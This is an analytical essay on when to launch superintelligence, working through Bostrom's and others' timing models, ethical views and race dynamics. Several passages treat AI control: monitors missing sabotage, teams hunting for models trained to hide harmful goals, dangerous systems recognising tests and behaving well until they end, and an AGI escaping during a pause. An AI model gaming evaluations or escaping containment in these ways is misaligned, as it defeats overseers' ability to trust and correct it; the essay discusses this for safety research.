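Suppose a monitor misses 1% of attempted sabotage in one generation of models, 2% in the next and 4% in the third. Researchers who think they understand the trend publish a prediction of 8% for the fourth generation before anyone trains it, and they are right. Although the monitor is getting worse, the correct prediction is a better reason for confidence than three perfect scores that nobody can explain, because it gives developers some idea of when to stop relying on the monitor. Missing only 1% in the fourth generation would have been a better result, but it would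 have shown that the researchers didn't understand their method.

One correct prediction could be luck, so the researchers would need to repeat the success over several generations of models, preferably across at least one big change in how developers train them. Superintelligence might come from such a change, and a pattern that holds only while companies scale up one training method would then be a poor guide. The predictions should also cover more than one kind of task, because results on chess and language tasks differed so much in Burns and colleagues' experiment.

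A different test is needed for hidden intentions. One team could train some models to conceal a harmful goal, and a second team could try to find them without knowing which ones they are. By repeating this with increasingly strong models and the same detection method, the teams could measure how quickly detection gets worse. This would address part of Greenblatt's problem, because the first team would know which models were hiding a goal even when the second team missed them. But a model trained to hide a goal may differ from one that developed the goal by itself.

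Developers could also be expected to do well on the easier problems first. One commenter on Barak's post asked that nobody advance the frontier further until failure rates are near zero on tasks that present models are already capable of doing properly. A failure rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks is close to that standard, but 30% in a replay of a real incident is not. Since developers can train a model to pass a test they know about, an outside evaluator should choose the test situations and keep them secret until the model is finished.

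With such a record, the step to the first AI that is able to take over could resemble many earlier steps that researchers had predicted correctly, though the record could not include that step itself. The record would also give developers a usable warning. If their predictions had been accurate for four generations and failed badly on the fifth, they would have a strong reason not to train the sixth until they knew why, even if the fifth had behaved better than expected.

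## Calculating how long to wait

Even a developer whose predictions keep coming true has to choose a launch date. A good record can support an estimate of catastrophe risk and of how fast research is lowering it, but turning those two numbers into a length of time takes a calculation. Bostrom's 2026 paper builds one up in stages, from a choice between launching now and never to a policy that responds to test results. In all of his models a catastrophe kills everyone, a success gives everyone a much longer life, and only people now alive count. (Leaving out future generations has a large effect on the answers.)

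### Launch now or never

Suppose people can launch superintelligence immediately or not at all. Bostrom estimates that without it, the average person would live 40 more years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

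If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect to live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence as long as *x* is below 97%. The break-even risk is this high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

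This is no argument for launching today, because it leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Now suppose people can launch whenever they like, and research keeps making the launch safer. The model needs four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub>, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5%
- *m*<sub>1</sub>, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
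- *p*<sub>0</sub>, the catastrophe risk of launching today
- *k*, the rate at which research lowers that risk, so that launching after *t* years carries a risk of *p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kt*</sup>

If risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *k* = −ln(1 − *g*). This makes *k* about 0.051 if risk falls 5% a year and about 0.69 if it falls 50% a year.

The average person's expected years of life, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

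E(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the average length of life afterwards. Differentiating gives

E′(*t*) = (e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>/*m*<sub>1</sub>) × [*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> + (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)*p*(*t*)]

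Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so waiting pays as long as the part inside is positive too, which means as long as

*p*(*t*) > (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

People should therefore wait until risk has fallen to the level on the right, and then launch. Solving for the time this takes gives

*t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

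Bostrom's appendix gives this formula with *r* in place of *k*. If the starting risk is already below the threshold, launching at once is best.

Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 50%, and research reduces it each year by 5% of its current level. Waiting a year makes the launch about 2.5 percentage points more likely to succeed. During that year 2.5% of people die, but each of them loses only a 50% chance of a long life, since the launch might have killed them anyway. The loss is therefore about 1.25 points, which is less than the gain, so waiting is worthwhile. As risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and each person who dies waiting loses a better chance of a long life. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is about 32%.

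If research achieves nothing, *k* is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, or 97%, the same break-even risk as in the choice between now and never. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of racing developers, where a month of delay is valuable because of what safety researchers learn in it. If they learn nothing, the delay only prolongs everyone's exposure to danger.

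### Level and rate in the same calculation

The following figures are worked from the model, with the same death rates throughout:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 30% | Wait if risk is now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | none |
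| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

Bostrom publishes a similar table with other starting risks, and the formula reproduces every entry except one. For a risk of 95% that falls 1% a year, his table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The correct wait for the entry beside it, a starting risk of 80%, is 14.3 years, so the error is probably a copying mistake.

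A lower level of risk always shortens the wait or leaves it at zero, but faster progress in reducing risk can lengthen or shorten it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by less than about 2.3% a year, people should launch at once because research is too slow to be worth waiting for. From the same starting point, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when risk falls by about 7.6% a year. At faster rates, the wait gets shorter because researchers finish the useful work sooner.

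Two advances in control that sound equally impressive can have opposite effects on how long to wait. If risk is 50% and falls 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years. A method that cuts today's risk to 30% without changing the rate makes it best to launch at once. If risk is 50% but falls only 1% a year, it is already best to launch at once. A research tool that raises that rate to 5% makes the best wait 8.8 years, even though today's risk is still 50%. If a single advance cuts the risk from 50% to 30% and doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, the best wait is four and a half years.

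A shorter wait can also be more valuable. If people launch superintelligence immediately at 50% risk, half of those now alive can expect to reach the new era. If the risk falls 5% a year, the best wait raises that share only to 55%, because about a fifth of those now alive die before the launch. If it falls 50% a year, the best wait is less than half as long and raises the share to 88%. Rejecting a four-year delay because research is progressing so fast would give up a large benefit.

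It is harder to accept the model's conclusion that, if progress is only 1% a year, launching a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone is better than waiting, because waiting would hardly reduce the risk. This assumes a fixed rate of progress, but people can change the rate. Suppose they spent two years building a research programme, learned nothing about safety in that time, and then halved the risk every year. Even with the extra deaths during the wait, about 83% of people would reach the new era instead of 50%. Slow progress is therefore at least as good a reason to improve the research as to stop waiting.

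### How much weight the numbers can bear

The exact length of the wait matters less than it appears to. With risk at 50% and falling 5% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, which gives an average of 774 further years of life. Launching after four years gives 755, and launching after fifteen gives 752. Being several years too early or too late therefore lowers the average by less than 3%.

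Life expectancy after a successful launch changes the wait much only if it is short. Raising it from 1,400 years to a million would shorten the wait from 8.8 years to 8.2, while lowering it to 60 would lengthen the wait to about 30 years. Bostrom also considers discounting, a better quality of life after launch and risk aversion, which can lengthen or shorten the wait.

The death rate is a more serious problem. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because, at a constant rate, that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But only about 0.78% of people alive die each year, so the model has people dying about three times too fast at the start of the wait, which biases it towards launching early. Using 0.78% lengthens the best wait. With risk starting at 50%, the wait rises from 8.8 years to about 28 if risk falls 5% a year, from 3.9 years to 5.6 if it falls 50% a year, and from zero to about 23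 years if it falls 1% a year.

These longer waits are too long because they assume a constant death rate of 0.78%, when the rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The right answers lie somewhere in between, but for waits of a few years the lower rate is much closer to the truth. The relation between level and rate still holds after this correction, but the claim that slow progress justifies an immediate launch at 50% does not.

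The least certain input is *k*, how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured *k*, which makes it hard to write a rule that depends on it.

### Binder's model of the same trade-off

Binder (2021), whom Bostrom cites, had already published a simpler timing model. It ignores individual deaths and finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Under this model, people should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the probability of a successful launch is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and launch when the two are equal.

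If that background risk is *h* a year and the risk from superintelligence falls at the rate *k*, the condition for launching is *p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*). This is Bostrom's threshold with extinction replacing ordinary death and no danger left after a success. Since extinction is much less likely than death in any given year, the threshold is far lower. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a risk from superintelligence that falls 10% a year, Binder's condition allows a launch at about 0.9%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about 38 years instead of 9.4.

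The two models can therefore lead to opposite advice, even with the same evidence and the same control method. McAleese guesses that the risk is 50% and falls by about one percentage point a year. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay would do harm equal to about 1.2 points of risk, which is more than the one point it would remove, so people should launch at once. In Binder's model, the harm would equal only about 0.05 points, so they should clearly wait.

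Binder's condition also gives a reason to worry about safety methods that everyone can copy. Suppose a government cares only about its own survival and sees a 1% chance each year that its enemies will destroy it. If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, the government would launch once that risk reached about 9%. A published method that cut the risk from 15% to 5% would therefore prompt it to launch, although humanity would still be much better off waiting.

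Neither model should be followed to its extremes. Under Binder's condition, if safety research achieves nothing, people should launch immediately at any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone. It would be better to work on lowering the background risk.

### Fast development and then a pause

The calculations so far assume that *k* stays the same from year to year. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to jump when AGI first becomes technically ready to deploy. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Afterwards they can test the actual system, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. The easiest improvements come first, so progress then slows again.

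His scenarios divide the time after AGI is ready into four stages. The table below applies the simple threshold to each of them, for a scenario in which AGI is ready now and carries a 50% risk:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Keep waiting while risk is above | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 2.0% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 7.8% | 26% |
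| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | 54% | – |

At the end of the second stage, risk is 26%. That is above the 7.8% threshold that applied until then but below the 32% threshold that applies afterward, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The same reasoning gives a pause of 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years for 80%. These match the pauses Bostrom reports, even though his calculation includes discounting and risk aversion.

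In this scenario people stop waiting because the productive research has run out, even though the launch still has more than a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. If an advance kept progress at 25% a year for another five years, the best pause would be more than four years longer and the remaining risk would be about 8%.

If safety work is most productive on the finished system, that is also a reason to reach that system quickly. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 50% and those five years can be shortened, Bostrom finds it best to skip them entirely, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. If the starting risk is 80%, being able to accelerate doesn't change the best launch date, because the early years of research are too valuable to give up. So building fast and then pausing is good advice only at some levels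 of risk, and it is bad advice for anyone who doubts that the pause will happen.

The best pause also depends on changes in the death rate. If medical progress cut the rate to 1/1,400 just as AGI became ready, the best pause from 50% would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. If new weapons or a war doubled the death rate, the best pause from 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

The multiphase model assumes that a finished AGI does no harm while researchers study it, which leaves out a danger that control research could directly reduce. Gan points out that a pause removes only step risk, while the state risk of operating the present model continues. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose the finished system has a 1% chance each month of escaping and causing a catastrophe. If the total risk starts at 50%, a pause of 3.6 months would lower it to about 37%. Extending the pause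 to 1.3 years would leave it at about 37%, because the added danger of an escape would cancel the benefit of the extra safety research. If a better containment method cut the monthly chance to 0.1%, the longer pause would lower the total risk to about 27%. Better containment could therefore be a good reason to wait a year longer before launch.

Gan also compares early and late pauses of the same length. Research during a late pause may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date before researchers need them. But a late pause doesn't reduce earlier dangers, so the case for saving the whole pause until the end is much weaker if the systems on the way to AGI could cause a catastrophe.

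### What a passed test is worth

The models so far assume that people know the risk and only need time to lower it. In practice they would be very unsure of the risk, and testing could tell them more. Bostrom adds tests to the multiphase model by supposing that a finished system's catastrophe risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Evaluators run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

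A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely. The new expected risk is the average of the seven risks, weighted by the chance of passing at each one, which comes to 0.685/3.5, or about 20%. After a second pass it is about 12%. Both figures ignore any improvement between tests. If the system fails the first test instead, expected risk rises to about 80%.

These are large changes for so little testing. If research lowers risk by 5% a year, the launch threshold is 32%, so passing one test would turn a wait of almost nine years into an immediate launch.

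But the calculation assumes that a system fails its test exactly as often as it would cause a catastrophe after launch. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, it will pass as easily as a safe one. When every system is sure to pass, passing is no evidence of safety, so expected risk stays at 50% however many tests the system takes.

Evaluators may not know which kind of test they have. Suppose they think there is an even chance that their tests work as Bostrom assumes and an even chance that every system would pass them:

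| Tests passed | Expected risk if the tests work | Expected risk if there is an even chance that every system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 39% |
| 10 | 4% | 41% |

If there is an even chance that the tests are worthless, expected risk is slightly higher after ten passes than after two. A long run of passes could mean that the system is safe or that the tests can't detect anything. Expected risk never falls below the 32% threshold, so no number of passes would justify launching at once. Evaluators would learn more by checking the tests themselves. The assumption of an even chance may not be too pessimistic, since recent models increasingly recognise alignment tests.

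Repeated tests also have to differ enough to count as separate evidence, because a system that passes the same test twice may have passed both times for the same bad reason.

When tests work, they can change the wait in either direction. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with AGI ready now, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, where research goes faster in the five-year stage, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15% to 17%. People are better off in both cases because developers launch safer systems early and hold back the ones that keep failing. Bostrom concludes that developers should adopt a policy that responds to evidence rather than set a launch date in advance. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

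### Pauses that go wrong

No one can simply choose the launch date a formula gives. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

Some failures would make the time useless. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real dangers, and *k* would then fall just as people began relying on it. Other failures would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes with less oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

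A pause could also use up people's willingness to pause again. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, they may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Bostrom expects a similar effect if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows.

A modest chance that a less careful developer will launch first can cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose launching now carries a 5% risk and a pause of 3.6 months would lower it to 3.5%, but there is a 25% chance that a less careful developer will use the time to launch a system with a 10% risk. The expected risk with the pause is then about 5.1%, slightly higher than the risk of launching at once.

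Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new system of enforcement, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any developer's lead is only a few months, which might cover the 3.6 months of most rapid progress but not 1.3 years. A longer pause would need governments, which would bring more of the dangers on his list.

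Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and keeps deciding to do it in a minute. The threshold offers some protection because it stays the same while the risk falls towards it. But if people keep expecting progress that doesn't arrive, each new calculation will give the same wait as the last. Anyone who begins a nine-year wait because they expect risk to fall from 50% by a tenth each year should write down that it ought to be about 36% after three years. If it is still 50% by then, they need a better research programme or a different plan.

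## How the answer depends on whose lives are counted

Two people who agree on today's catastrophe risk, how fast research lowers it and the yearly death rate can still favor launch dates for superintelligence that are decades apart if they disagree about whose lives to count.

Bostrom's models take a person-affecting view, so they count only people who already exist. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a version of this view and asks whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object to a bystander who doesn't help, but nobody can object to never having been created. On an impersonal view, the loss of people who could have existed still matters. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why many people find both views appealing. Declining to create someone looks like "a victimless crime",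 yet future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable.

The views differ most over extinction, which would also prevent every later life.

### One case, two dates

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive get the most years of life if superintelligence is launched in 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%.

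Now suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that other dangers carry an extinction risk *h* of 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure). Humanity survives if nothing else destroys it before the launch and the launch then goes well. The probability of this is

S(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*))

where *p*(*t*) = 0.5e<sup>−*kt*</sup> and *k* is about 0.051. Differentiating gives

S′(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × [(*h* + *k*)*p*(*t*) − *h*]

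Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the risk *p*(*t*) falls to the threshold of *h*/(*h* + *k*), which here is 0.001/0.0523, or about 1.9%. That takes (1/*k*) × ln(0.5/0.0191), or about 64 years.

Launching after 8.8 years gives humanity a 68% chance of survival, and launching after 64 years raises it to 92%. But after 64 years only about a fifth of the people now alive would be left, and the wait would cut the average person's remaining life from 774 years to about 310. The gap between the dates is probably smaller than 55 years, because a more realistic death rate than Bostrom's would push back the earlier, person-affecting date.

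The wait on the impersonal view depends heavily on the background risk, which is the yearly chance that other dangers end humanity. At 1% the wait is 22 years, and if natural disasters were the only other danger it would be nearly 200. The two views would give the same wait, 8.8 years, only if the background risk were about 2.4%.

The same advance in control can also matter very differently on the two views. If a new method cut the risk from 50% to 30% without speeding up research, people who count only existing lives should launch at once. People who care only about survival should still wait 54 years. Faster research does much more to bring the dates together:

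| Yearly fall in risk, starting from 50% | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If safety research were halving the risk every year, the ethical disagreement would concern a delay of four or five years. That might still be longer than any developer's lead, but it would be much easier to settle than a disagreement about half a century.

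### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

People who count only existing lives can still disagree about what makes those lives go well. Bostrom adds three considerations to his model one at a time. For a starting risk of 50%, his tables give these waits:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | none |
| Later years count less (3% discount rate) | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
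| Discounting, and life is twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | none |
| Discounting, better life and moderate risk aversion | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting matters because most of the benefit of superintelligence is far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 further years of life are worth about as much as 33 years lived now, and 40 further years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes the average person's future less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, so it justifies less risk.

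Discounting can shorten the wait before launch if life becomes better afterward, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon. If life is equally good before and after launch and risk falls 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

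However, a better life after launch shortens the wait only up to a point. If life were ten times as good instead of twice as good, the wait would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1, and no improvement could bring it below about 3.6. This is because a better future gives people more to gain by launching sooner, but also more to lose if the launch goes wrong.

Bostrom models risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. He takes the strength of this effect from health economics, and at his middle setting, twice as much life is about 1.67 times as good. Someone with these preferences would accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately only if the chance of death were below about 40%. Most people seem much more cautious than that. The underlying studies also considered lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about what people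 would risk to gain centuries of life.

### Why the old and the young want different dates

The average of 40 remaining years obscures a conflict between people who have more time left and people who have less. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk at 50% and falling 5% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 15 years, while someone with 20 years left should want to wait about six months. Someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, as they would at any risk below 66%. The old and the ill have less to lose from a failed launch and are less likely to live until a safer one.

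Bostrom argues that the poor and the miserable should also prefer earlier dates, since they would be giving up less. A *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should therefore launch sooner than someone who weighs everybody equally. This assumes the worst-off would share in the benefits. If poor people got the new treatments decades late or not at all, they would face the same chance of extinction for much less benefit, and many of them should prefer to wait.

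One reply is that people in their eighties have already had a full life, so the young should have priority. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best wait significantly longer. But he thinks it is plausible mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value the time they have, though it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives for more of it.

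Many older people care about their grandchildren, but Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents. It may cancel out on average, but it makes age a poor guide to what any one person would choose.

### How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculations comes from longer life. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) starts with prosperity instead and asks when faster economic growth would be worth a risk of extinction. The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

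In the simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it has a 1% chance of ending humanity. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), values a year of life in the United States at about six times a person's yearly consumption. In the model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

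If each doubling of income is always worth the same amount (logarithmic utility), the ratio rises slowly. People should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio is already too high, and they should never start.

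A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch, which is closer to the decision about superintelligence. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Benefit of AI | Nearly logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

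With a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth can improve a life only so much. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. So if a control method left a 10% risk of extinction, prosperity alone would not justify a launch, but it might be justified if it also doubled lifespans.

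In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But the comparison is between using the AI now and never using it. People who could get the same benefits later, at lower risk, would have no reason to accept a 90% risk today.

Jones acknowledges that delay might be best while safety is still improving. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses, and a 2025 correction to that work finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

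### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is appalled that Bostrom leaves out future generations, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people take them seriously. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission and says he may never get round to the impersonal analysis. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation, but he still holds Bostrom responsible for which calculation he chose to publish first.

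The criticism is a little harsh, since the restriction is in the paper's title. It is fairer when applied to the comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery, the part most readers will remember, because when a patient dies in surgery, the rest of humanity survives.

Häggström also doubts that existing people want what the model assumes. Most people would probably not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense to them, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. These objections don't depend on giving any weight to people who may never exist, because a person-affecting view can still count an existing parent's wish for humanity to continue.

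Häggström's remedy is consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. A vote would give the young and the old a way to settle a conflict that they can't settle by calculation, though it wouldn't make a launch any safer.

Bostrom says in a footnote that catastrophe risk could also mean the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter on his LessWrong post points out that the simplest model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. At the 32% risk in the example above, the gamble is equivalent to killing about two and a half billion people so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost everyone would find such a massacre monstrous. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, because the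 survivors of a massacre could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers match. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of murder, but it doesn't address the point about descendants. Jones concedes a similar limitation of *The AI Dilemma*, which counts a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could lower the acceptable risk.

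Bostrom thinks it is useful to work out the implications of the person-affecting view separately, though he doesn't claim that the view is correct. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethical view, or one party in a "moral parliament". He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people today, and they leave their successors large debts.

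His critics answered that governments do make plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. They seem right, and it matters a great deal whether future people get a little weight or none.

### Choosing a date without settling the ethics

Another participant in the discussion used Bostrom's basic model to ask what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 50% example, this willingness would delay the launch from 8.8 years to about 22 and halve the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%. The average person could still expect to live almost 700 more years.

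Someone unsure which view is right could score each launch date on each view, as a share of the best result possible on that view, and weight the two scores equally. The best date is then about 18 years away, at a risk of about 20%. If they simply added up lives instead, the future ones could be so numerous that even a small chance that the impersonal view is correct would push the date close to 64 years away, unless they also distrusted predictions about the distant future.

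Bad compromises are easier to identify. Waiting 15 years instead of 8.8 lowers existing people's life expectancy by only 3% but raises humanity's chance of survival from 68% to 76%. Waiting 64 years instead of 50 raises that chance by about half a percentage point but cuts existing people's remaining life expectancy by a quarter. Someone who takes both views seriously should therefore avoid the dates that the pure views recommend, 8.8 and 64 years.

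They can also make the choice less painful by supporting longevity medicine. If it cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait for people now alive in this example would rise from 8.8 years to about 53, close to the wait that is best for humanity's survival.

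## How rivals and developers respond to better control

The calculations so far assume that developers behave the same way when the risk changes. But a method that makes each advance safer may encourage them to make more advances.

Suppose each advance in capability carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a developer is willing to make one. A new method halves the risk of each advance to 5%, and the developer feels safe enough to make three. The chance of surviving all three is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the total risk rises from 10% to about 14%. With two advances, the total risk would have been almost unchanged, at 9.75%.

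This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the developer also gets the benefits of two more advances. It is probably a mistake if the developer keeps most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk, or if the developer makes the extra advances only because a rival is doing the same.

### When one developer spends the gain on speed

This behaviour is called *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the EA Forum, cites a 1975 study in which drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Its AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

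The essay's model has a single developer and no rivals. Safety researchers first achieve a level of safety *S*, and the developer then chooses a level of capability *C*. The chance of survival is e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>, and survival is worth *C* + *k* to the developer, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if *S* is less than *k*.

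If *k* and *S* are both 1, the developer builds nothing and everyone survives. Doubling *S* makes AI worth building, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. Doubling it again lowers the chance to 47%. The developer gains each time by its own reckoning, but the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

Making aircraft safer than the Wright brothers' prototypes increased the total number of crashes, because hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed that often. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly. AI developers would similarly have little to gain from recklessness if extra capability stopped being worth much, but nobody knows whether superintelligence has such a point.

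A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* points out that developers can use a safety gain to move faster only if they have been holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work lowers the risk without speeding them up. The commenter did not see developers holding back at the time. By late 2026, however, companies were keeping some models from the public partly for safety reasons, so a method that made those models seem safe enough would probably lead to their earlier release.

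### What competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

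Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. If μ and *e* both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, removes the risk in the two-team case.

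The model has no separate term for a control method, but a method that halves how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect as doubling μ. The risk then falls from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher μ reduces risk in all their scenarios, so in this model, making precautions slow teams down less also reduces risk.

A method could instead lower the risk at every level of precautions without making the precautions any cheaper. Skimping then becomes less dangerous and wins just as many races. Working this through for two teams gives:

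| Cut in risk at any given level of precautions | Precautions each team takes | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | half of the maximum | 50% |
| A third | none | 67% |
| Half | none | 50% |
| Three quarters | none | 25% |

The smaller improvements in control fail to lower the risk because both teams respond by dropping their precautions. Once they have none left to drop, any further improvement lowers the risk.

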